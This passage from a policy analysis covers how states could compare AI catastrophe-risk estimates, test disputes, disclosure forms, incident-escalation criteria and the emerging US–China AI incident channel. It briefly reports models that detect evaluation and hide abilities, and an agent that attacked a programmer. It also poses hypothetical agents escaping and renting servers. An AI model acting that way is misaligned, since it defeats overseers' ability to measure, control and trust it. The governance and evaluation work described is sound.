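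Suppose States A and B agree on a three-level scale of cyber capability. At level 1 a model helps with individual steps of an attack, at level 2 it carries out ordinary attacks alone, and at level 3 it defeats well-defended targets. Each state estimates the chance that a serious attempt succeeds when attackers have the best model available.

| Best available model | State A's chance of success | State B's chance of success | Gap |
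|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 4 times |
| Level 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 times |
| Level 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | None |

Both columns rise with the level, so both states are using the scale correctly. If today's best model is at level 2, the states agree on its level, but their estimates of the risk still differ tenfold.

Two states that agree on a model's capability level may still estimate its risk differently, because the level leaves out how easily attackers can get the model and what they can do with it. Suppose attackers can succeed only with a version whose safeguards they have removed or bypassed. State A thinks one group in five will get such a version and one in 20 of those groups will succeed, so it puts each group's chance of success at 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. State B thinks one group in ten will get it and one in 100 of those will succeed, which gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The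 states could not settle who is right about access by testing the model's raw capability.

A capability level describes only part of the risk, which also depends on intent and defences. A highly capable model adds nothing to the number of attempts if nobody wants to misuse it, and a good vaccine programme can stop a pathogen that a model helped to make. The Shanghai laboratory's risk analysis handles this well by separately examining the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible.

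The states would also react differently to the same news. Suppose a new model reaches level 3, and their estimates of attempts and defences stay the same. State A's yearly rate would triple from 0.01 to 0.03, while State B's would rise thirtyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.003. State B would be far more shocked, though its estimate would still be lower because it expects fewer attempts.

Agreement on levels is still useful. It lets each state say, before any model reaches level 3, what it would believe if one did. It also shows where an experiment might help. Researchers could give volunteers a level 2 model and a practice network, and count how many complete an attack. If one in 20 did, that would support State A's view of what attackers can do with the model, though the volunteers might be more or less skilled than real criminals.

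### Disputes over the tests

States that accept the same descriptions of capability levels can still disagree about which level a model has reached. The answer depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. If a model completes an intrusion in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One institute could therefore report 10% and another 65% for the same model on the same task. The 65% figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the 10% figure is more relevant if a single failure sets off an alarm.

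Testers also have to choose which version of a model to examine. The public version may refuse to attack anything, so a low score could reflect its training to refuse rather than a lack of ability. A version without safeguards gives a better idea of what someone who stole the weights could do. Better tools, longer time limits and more computing power can also raise the score. When members of the international network jointly tested AI agents in 2025, they mainly wanted to learn how choices like these affect results, and they used the exercise to improve their methods rather than to rank the models.

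Some models behave differently when tested, which makes the problem worse. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes laboratory studies and developers' evaluations in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour. A model that hid its abilities would be assigned too low a level, and repeating the test in a second country might not reveal the error.

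Deciding whether to keep test questions secret is harder. If states publish the questions, developers can train models on them, raising scores without a matching gain in ability. But if states keep them secret, a rival can't check the result. Governments have reason to doubt each other's results, since a state might want its companies' models rated low to spare them restrictions, or high for prestige.

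The World Internet Conference proposes jointly developed testing platforms and mutual recognition of test results. Mutual recognition would require the two sides to agree on the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the state of the safeguards. They could publish a practice set of questions and each write half of a secret set, which they would use once and then disclose. This would be expensive, but would cost much less than training a frontier model.

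### Common risk classes

The World Internet Conference goes further and recommends an internationally recognised system for classifying AI risks. It names the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a relevant precedent but doesn't define any classes for AI. It suggests using the classes to decide who deals with a risk. Experts would discuss routine risks, professional bodies would join them for risks to particular sectors, and senior government leaders would handle the most serious risks.

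The nuclear scale rates the seriousness of events that have already happened, so an AI version would be most useful for sorting incident reports. States couldn't use it to judge how dangerous a new model is before something goes wrong.

In 2025, experts brought together by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed common risk tiers for advanced AI. Risk tiers have to cover more than capability; for example, an open-weight model belongs in a higher tier than an identical model available only through a closely monitored service.

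Tiers like these would be more useful to governments than capability levels, but harder to agree on. If the top tier began at a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, State A, which estimates the chance at 1%, would put today's AI in that tier, but State B, which estimates it at 0.01%, would not.

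## Disclosing the assumptions behind national estimates

States A and B estimate the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and 0.01% a year, and they disagree about which tier today's AI belongs in. They can't tell why from the percentages alone. If each state filled in an assumption-disclosure template, the standard form for explaining a national estimate, their analysts could trace the difference to particular entries.

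### What a state would enter

| Field | What the state writes |
|---|---|
| Event and period | The harm that counts as a catastrophe, and the years the estimate covers |
| Systems | Which models it considered, including foreign, open-weight and unreleased ones |
| Threat routes | Each path to the catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on power grids, plus a line for routes nobody has thought of |
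| Factors | For each route, the attempts per year, the chance of success and the chance that defences fail, each with a best estimate, a low value and a high value |
| Evidence | What each factor rests on (incident records, capability levels, intelligence reports) and how good that evidence is |
| Expert judgement | How many experts it asked, how it chose them, whether they answered separately and how far they disagreed |
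| Safeguards | Which ones it assumes will be working |
| What would change the estimate | A result that would make the state raise or lower each factor |
| Withheld material | What kind of evidence it left out, why, and whether any outsider has checked it |

Officials will probably be tempted to skip the line on safeguards because they take existing safeguards for granted. But if State A assumes that thieves will run stolen copies of models without monitoring, and State B assumes that developers will keep monitoring their models, the two estimates describe different situations and could both be right.

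The low and high values matter even for measured quantities. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 would not prove that another model is better.

There is no public sign that any group of states has drafted or used a form like this for AI catastrophe. The closest document from several governments is probably *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026 as advice for independent testers. It covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests, and includes an instruction to record every change to a test and its effect on the results. It does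 not cover how to interpret the results. It also omits tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a human user, which are most of what an analyst would need to estimate an attacker's chance of success from a test score.

China is outside the network and has taken part in similar work only unofficially. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes a Track 2 dialogue in which American, Chinese and other experts spent nearly two years on a document about testing military AI. States that wanted a form for national estimates would have to assemble it from tools that scientists, food regulators and AI researchers built for other purposes.

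### The IPCC's words and how people read them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long given its authors a common language for uncertainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence, which is not a probability, runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, and each of its seven terms has a range. For example, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence and judgement behind each key finding.

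The likelihood terms would be useless for States A and B. Yearly chances of 1% and 0.01% are both "exceptionally unlikely", so the terms would hide a hundredfold disagreement. The confidence terms would work better. State A could report high confidence in its count of attempts and low confidence in its estimate of their chance of success, and State B would then know that the second figure was more open to argument.

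Experiments also give reason to be wary of probability words, particularly between English and Chinese speakers. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, asked 110 students in London and 84 in Jinan to put a number on each IPCC term. The IPCC's official Chinese report had translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students read it as a probability of zero. Correct translations didn't solve the problem, as the median Chinese reading of "likely" was 50%, and of "very likely" 70%. Only 6% of the Chinese students and 37% of the British students gave the seven terms numbers in the order the IPCC intends. When the researchers repeated the study with people in parks, the figures were 9% and 20%.

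Printing numbers next to the words helps somewhat. David Budescu and his colleagues tested this on more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. The numbers doubled the share of readings that matched the IPCC's meaning for the most extreme terms, according to Fordham University, where he worked. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that the share rose from 27% to 40% across all the terms, so most readings were still wrong even with the numbers printed.

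Diplomats' scientific advisers may also confuse confidence with likelihood. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed experts who were contributing to IPCC reports. For "likely" with high confidence, 50% of the ranges they gave fell within the official one, compared with 18% for "likely" with medium confidence. Many experts seem to let their confidence in the evidence affect how they interpret the probability, which the two separate scales are meant to prevent.

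Nobody in these studies read a whole disclosure form, and none of the phrases concerned AI, so the studies can't show how well officials would understand such a form. They are still a strong argument for stating every factor as a number.

### Numbers with their weaknesses attached

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) already works that way. Its scientists identify the gaps in their knowledge and work out what these mean for their conclusion, following the method in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018). EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* then has them report an overall result for the uncertainties they could quantify, usually as a probability or a range, and describe each one they couldn't. EFSA also tells them to state exactly what a probability refers to and always to give its numerical range.

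The list of unquantified uncertainties may be the most useful part for AI. If State B wrote that it could not estimate the chance of an AI system escaping from one of its own laboratories, readers would know that B's estimate of 0.0001 covers only misuse, and wouldn't mistake it for reassurance about loss of control.

A scheme called NUSAP records in more detail where each number came from. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed it in 1990, and the letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. State A's count of attempts would have the numeral 10, the unit "serious attempts per year" and a spread of perhaps 3 to 30. The assessment is the analysts' judgment of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree is a set of scores, commonly from 0 to 4, for things like how much direct observation the number is based on and whether anyone has checked it independently. A figure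 from one informant might score 1 for observation, while a figure from court records might score 4.

Analysts can then plot each input's pedigree against its effect on the final uncertainty. An input with a weak pedigree and a large effect deserves study first. The scores are judgements too, and a government may well rate its own sources too highly, so it would be sensible for each state to score the other's inputs as well as its own.

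### Test results and safety cases

If a state bases its estimate of the chance of success partly on tests of AI models, it has to explain those tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a standard for this, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with the help of 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Some cover basic details that can change the meaning of a score, such as the number of questions, the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test. For example, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder, and readers would need to know that to compare the new scores with the old ones.

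Other criteria suit a national estimate even better. A developer should report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would disprove its conclusion, whether it committed to those conditions in advance, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. McCaslin and colleagues judge only the reporting, so a poor test could still meet every criterion if it were described thoroughly.

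A safety case can show how a government gets from a test score to a probability, which test results alone don't explain. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write one arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. The writer lists the ways the model could cause harm, derives test tasks that stand in for each one, specifies the test conditions and explains how the results support the claim of safety. Other states can then challenge each step. For instance, State B's estimate of 0.001 might depend on the claim that a model that fails on a practice network would also fail against a real bank, which State A may not believe.

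A developer writes a safety case to show that a risk is acceptable, whereas a national form should not argue for a particular conclusion. But states could copy the practice of keeping safety cases up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. If officials revised a national estimate of AI risk only every few years, it would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

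### The form filled in for States A and B

Suppose both states agree on the event (an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people), the period (one year) and the list of systems. Their remaining entries might look like this.

| Entry | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 (3 to 30) | 1 (0.3 to 3) |
| Basis | Intelligence reports and accounts that developers banned | Criminal prosecutions |
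| Chance an attempt succeeds | 0.01 (0.003 to 0.03) | 0.001 (0.0003 to 0.003) |
| Basis | Exercises by its own security agency | Judgement of eight specialists |
| Chance defences fail | 0.1 (0.03 to 0.3) | 0.1 (0.03 to 0.3) |
| Basis | Developers' monitoring | Police and health services |
| Withheld | Sources of the intelligence | Names of the specialists |
| Would reconsider if | A joint review found only one or two real attempts a year | A model succeeded in several of 300 practice attacks |
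| Yearly rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A's rate is a hundred times B's because 10 × 10 × 1 = 100. In logarithms to base 10, where each unit is a factor of ten, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log(0.01 ÷ 0.0001) = log(10 ÷ 1) + log(0.01 ÷ 0.001) + log(0.1 ÷ 0.1)

2 = 1 + 1 + 0

Half of the disagreement therefore comes from attempts, half from success and none from defences. Logarithms give this split whichever figure the analyst changes first, but with subtraction the split depends on the order. If an analyst starts with B's figures and substitutes A's number of attempts, the rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. Substituting A's chance of success then raises it to 0.01, so success seems to account for 91% of the gap. If the analyst makes the changes in the opposite order, attempts seem to account for 91%.

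The states could then study the two disputed factors together. For the number of attempts, each could apply the other's counting rule, so A would count its prosecutions and B would count its banned accounts. If A's count fell to one, A would also have to reconsider its estimate of an attempt's chance of success, since the cases it dropped may have been the hopeless ones.

The chance of success is easier to test, at least for cyberattacks, which an AI agent can attempt on a practice network. Nobody could run the same experiment with pathogens. If an agent made 300 independent attempts and all of them failed, the probability of that result would be about 5% if A's figure were right (0.99³⁰⁰) and about 74% if B's were (0.999³⁰⁰). The result would therefore favour B's figure by a factor of 15, provided the practice network resembled real targets.

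The form would also raise doubts about the one factor on which the states agree, because it would show that their matching numbers rest on different assumptions. A's 0.1 depends on AI companies noticing the attack, while B's depends on police and doctors stopping it. If these defences are separate, each state has left one out, and the true chance of failure could be much lower than 0.1.

### How disclosure could fail

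Officials can fill in every line of a disclosure form without giving any useful information. State B might write every year that it "considered all relevant evidence". ISED expects evaluators to use report templates increasingly often but warns that overly rigid formats encourage gaming. Even careful scientists depart from a common format. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that critics found IPCC authors applying the panel's uncertainty language inconsistently, and that by 2020 the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010. The best defence against boilerplate is to require entries that are hard to write vaguely, such as a number for each factor and the result that would change that number. A form that repeats last year's wording after a year in which AI models improved greatly would also warrant a follow-up call.

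Deliberate omission is worse, because the form may still look excellent. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. The equivalent for AI would be to report only how a model performs with its safeguards on. Specific questions make this harder, since a state would have to leave a visible blank or lie. A rival government's analysts also have more reason to look for omissions than most readers of company reports do, but they could not detect a well-constructed lie from the form alone.

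Secrecy is a more legitimate reason for leaving things out. State A can't explain how it learned of ten plots without endangering its informants, and publishing the methods that defeated a model's safeguards would help attackers. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers who must fix the problem. Under STREAM, a company that withholds sensitive details should show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement. Third-party review works less well between rival states, which may not trust any of the same institutions with their secrets. They could at least report whether the withheld evidence raised or lowered the estimate, and roughly by how much.

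A form can't make people write down assumptions they haven't noticed. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not fully understanding a system. They also suggest that experts write down their own views before a group discussion, because groups converge and become overconfident. A missing assumption can have a large effect. Suppose both states overlooked a route to catastrophe with a yearly rate of 0.002. The true totals would then be 0.012 for A and 0.0021 for B, so A's estimate would be slightly low and B's would be 21 times too low. The true totals would differ by a factor of about 6, while the states' estimates differ by a factor of 100. Exchanging forms is probably the best remedy available, because analysts in another country, with different training and different worries, are more likely to notice what is missing. It won't help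 with assumptions that both countries have missed.

The factors may also depend on one another. Suppose nine of State A's ten attempts each year are by amateurs who never succeed, and one is by a skilled group with a 0.1 chance of success. The average chance of success is 0.01, as A reported. If defences fail 5% of the time against amateurs and 55% of the time against the skilled group, their average failure rate is 0.1. Multiplying the ten attempts by these two averages gives a yearly rate of 0.01, but the real rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055, more than five times as high. States can avoid this error by filling in separate lines for different kinds of attacker and by estimating how defences would perform against attempts that had already succeeded.

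Dependence also affects the ranges. Suppose each factor in the table could be wrong by about a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a log scale, the combined error is a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. A's range is then 0.0015 to 0.067 and B's is 0.000015 to 0.00067, so they don't overlap. If all three errors move together, perhaps because each state relied on the same few pessimists or optimists for every factor, the combined error is a factor of 27. A's range then starts at 0.00037 and B's reaches 0.0027, so the ranges overlap and the two estimates could be consistent with the same true rate. An analyst can't tell whether the states contradict each other without knowing how they arrived at their factors, which is a good reason to include the line on expert judgement.

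### Disclosing assumptions without a number

A government that would never publish an estimate, such as a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, might still publish some of the assumptions behind it. It couldn't publish all three factors, since anyone could multiply them to get the estimate. But it could leave out one factor, or describe only changes, such as a doubling of attempts since last year. It could also publish conditional judgements, such as how much it would raise its estimate if a model succeeded in a joint trial.

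Scientific bodies allow for this. When experts understand a quantity poorly, Mastrandrea and colleagues ask them to describe the evidence, the level of agreement and the main factors affecting it, without assigning even a level of confidence. EFSA lists an "inconclusive assessment" among the eight ways its scientists may express uncertainty.

A form without numbers would let State B learn that State A relies on intelligence reports, worries about stolen models and assumes developers will keep monitoring. This information would be useful, and B might find an error in it. But B couldn't tell whether the states disagree more about how likely attempts are or how likely they are to succeed, so the states would have little basis for choosing what to study first. Officials would also resort to words like "unlikely", with the results that Harris and colleagues found.

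The states could instead exchange their numbers in confidence and publish only the gaps between them: a tenfold difference on attempts, a tenfold difference on success, and no difference on defences. The public would learn where the two governments disagree without learning how high either estimate is. Each government would still know the other's figures, so this would suit a state that fears its own voters and markets more than its rival.

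## Which step comes first, and the US–China incident channel

Exchanging national risk estimates, even in confidence, takes more trust than Washington and Beijing have now. Most proposals begin with something smaller, but people disagree about whether that should be a definition of an AI incident or a way of telling the other side about one. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they didn't define "incident".

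### The case for definitions first

Officials who have to warn a foreign government about "serious incidents" need to know which incidents count as serious. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent copies itself to one outside server and stops there. Beijing might decide in good faith that this doesn't qualify. If Washington thinks it does and later learns of the incident, it may take Beijing's silence for concealment.

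*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues for settling such questions early, because if the two sides can't agree on what a "major risk" is, they can't coordinate on anything that follows. It also points out that without notification, nobody builds up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. A good definition therefore needs cases, which need notification, which in turn needs a definition, so governments have to start with a rough one.

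The most detailed argument for doing the groundwork first comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They wrote rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. They cut 27 candidate considerations down to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

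1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Do existing laws exclude this kind of case, such as military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of control by the developer? If so, the assessor escalates at once, without waiting for harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
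5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach at least level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it take international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries share?

The assessor ends with one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means other countries needn't respond. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

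| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | It met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Many smaller harms added up |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Many smaller harms added up |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | They formed a pattern, crossed borders and did lasting damage |
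| Russian-linked websites that seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | They formed a pattern, crossed borders and did lasting damage |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | It did little harm but could have done much more |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its code | Alert | It fell short of the conditions for escalation |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
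| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Existing rules exclude military use |
| School shooting after OpenAI allegedly failed to report the attacker's chats | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but didn't cause it |

When a case was hard to classify, the team usually traced the difficulty to something other than the rule itself. They describe three layers, with data at the bottom (who can detect what), definitions in the middle (what counts as an incident and how to score its harm) and triggers on top. A gap in one layer affects the layers above it. Nobody can score a harm that has no category, and a threshold is useless if nobody has the data to test it. "Definitions first" is a slight simplification, because even a government with a perfect definition of loss of control can't report a case that no developer was monitoring for.

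### How incident rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also describe four patterns in current rules, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, that cause officials to miss incidents.

One is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see that thieves have copied a model's weights but never find out what they did with them, so a law that requires a report only after confirmed harm will usually produce it too late or not at all. The team would require an earlier report when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the damage.

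Rules can also miss harm if they apply to each incident separately. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while all the images together might score 4 or 5. EU financial rules already require banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause.

Some legal thresholds are hard to check quickly. A developer would struggle to work out within days whether an incident infringed EU laws that protect fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are much clearer, but a data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would meet neither. The EU's financial rules instead use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

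The last problem is continuous harm. The paper cites OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm of this kind has no start or end date and always crosses borders, so an incident rule would trigger alerts either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tolerable rate and escalating when it is exceeded, much as banks do with fraud losses.

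For States A and B, which define a catastrophe as a sudden disaster with at least 1,000 deaths, waiting for harm is by far the most important of these problems. Weights could be stolen or an agent could escape weeks before anyone dies, and a warning would help during those weeks.

### What ten incidents can show

The study is small, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. For example, the case of the agent that attacked a programmer received only an alert, but another team might have called it a loss of developer control and escalated it immediately. The decisions to escalate the deepfake and psychological-harm cases are even less certain. Neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the quantified scale, and the scale has no way to add up harm across categories. The team escalated both by judging the total harm, so two of the five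 escalations rest on a step that the rules don't fully define.

The study also had no independent answer key, so it can't give an error rate. Even if the ten incidents had been a random sample and the team had classified every one correctly, the true error rate could still have been as high as 26%, because a team with that error rate would get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team picked the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, not at random.

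The walkthroughs show fairly convincingly that particular triggers fail when a particular definition or source of data is missing. They don't show that governments should finish their definitions before they start talking. Two of the researchers, Gomez and Machado, say nearly the opposite in a summary of their work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* They recommend working definitions that would be usable now, "even if imperfect", and that governments could improve later.

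### Diseases that governments must always report

The World Health Organization (WHO) manages with very few definitions for its most urgent cases. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other outbreaks, officials must notify the WHO if they answer yes to at least two of four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to limits on travel or trade?

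The always-notify list exists because waiting can make an outbreak much worse. If cases double every three days, a government that waits ten days to be sure will report about ten times as many. Gomez and colleagues modelled their conditions for immediate escalation on this list. The comparison works well for stolen weights, because a developer can't recall a copy once thieves have passed it on.

An AI version would need only a few working definitions. Governments could define weight theft as the unauthorised copying of a complete model to a machine its developer doesn't control, and apply the rule to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, without first agreeing on capability levels. But the United States would have to make most of the reports, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and nobody needs to steal them. Loss of control would be a fairer trigger for reports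 but harder to define, since no test can confirm that an agent has escaped its operators' control the way a laboratory test can confirm smallpox.

Even a clear duty to report doesn't guarantee that a state will do so. The WHO can't fine a government that doesn't report an outbreak, and a rival state would have even less leverage over a government that didn't report an AI accident.

### How the US–China channel came about

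After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold a government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did say the two sides would discuss a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The incident channel emerged from trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. On the Chinese side, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of economic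 and trade consultations.

Five days later the leaders reached an agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, each of which covers AI in only three sentences. In them, the governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, schedule the next exchange for no later than November, and agree to establish the incident channel. Neither text requires either government to report anything. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

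Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that he said the two governments were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. They would also exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but they made no commitment to slow development. The dialogue itself was still being set up, according to Xinhua's account of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

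Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. According to the Chinese readout, they promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over chips were unresolved. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the next round of the AI dialogue was still due that month, and proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place on time.

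### What nobody has defined in public

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments had not said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. They may have settled some of this in private.

Each gap could cause trouble by itself. Suppose an agent from a Chinese laboratory escapes and starts renting servers in Virginia. Without a trigger, officials in Beijing have to decide whether the escape is serious enough to admit to. Without named staff, their message may go to a trade official who can't judge it. Without rules for what follows, Beijing can't know whether the Americans will quietly ask the cloud company to shut the servers down or announce the escape at a press conference. If Beijing expects a press conference, it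 will probably wait until it is sure, and by then the agent may have moved.

### A design for the channel

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had outlined a channel after the May summit. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary arrangement between the two countries, with no enforceable commitments, limited to technical facts about incidents. Neither side would use it to assign blame or trade intelligence. Civilian agencies would run it, because military links are more likely to break down when relations worsen.

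Earlier hotlines justify that worry. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too long in a fast-moving cyberattack. China also left it unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon dispute of 2023. Elmgren and Koh therefore want officials to use the AI channel regularly for non-urgent exchanges. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

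The design has three tiers, which set when and how each side uses the channel. It builds on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A common notification template would keep the messages comparable. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing it partly on the OECD's reporting form. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services.

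Their working definition of an incident covers only a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow-moving problems and would have attacks clearly attributed to a state handled elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues list the espionage campaign that used Claude Code among the incidents they would escalate, but this channel probably wouldn't handle it. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July might not meet the definition either, because it hardly called for a large-scale response. A risk estimate would lose useful evidence without such near misses, so the routine exchanges would have to cover them.

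Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has mature domestic incident reporting, and that a government with poor information could confuse its counterpart. They still wouldn't wait, because a channel takes time to negotiate, AI risks are growing quickly, and a voluntary channel has little downside. This is persuasive up to a point, but a channel that carries poor information can do harm. If Washington sent Beijing two false alarms in the first year, Chinese officials might take the third warning less seriously.

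IAPS has since published a broader plan, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, though it may not be the full version of the report that Elmgren and Koh previewed. It proposes a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Participants would include companies as well as technical officials. They would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The cybersecurity representatives would cover both military and non-military matters, so the dialogue would be less strictly civilian than the earlier design.

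### Who would answer the phone

The Asia Society analysis gives a reason to doubt that agreements between leaders will lead to results without capable agencies to support them. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with the authority to make decisions about them. In these conditions, it argues, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

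CAISI has agreements to test models from leading American companies, but they are voluntary, and it can't block a release. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of trade negotiations, but his Treasury staff is small and has little experience with AI. China's Foreign Ministry represents the country abroad but lacks technical capacity, and no Chinese agency has clear responsibility for evaluating frontier models. CnAISDA, the Chinese network that foreigners often treat as an AI safety institute, does no testing itself, although several of its members do.

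The two governments have already tried a dialogue staffed by the wrong people. Diplomats and White House generalists ran the Geneva talks of May 2024, and the talks didn't survive the change of administration. The Asia Society blames this primarily on the lack of technical staff with authority. The effect of staffing is hard to separate from that of the change of president, which might well have ended a better-staffed dialogue too.

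The argument is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Agreeing on capability levels requires both countries to have evaluators who can test models and officials who will act on the results, while passing on a warning about stolen weights requires only a few people who understand the message and can reach the right company that night. The dialogue might also help create the missing agencies, as the Asia Society hopes, because each side will have to decide whom to send.

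### Proposals for doing things in stages

The published plans mostly agree on what to work on but differ about where to start.

| Proposal | Where it starts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
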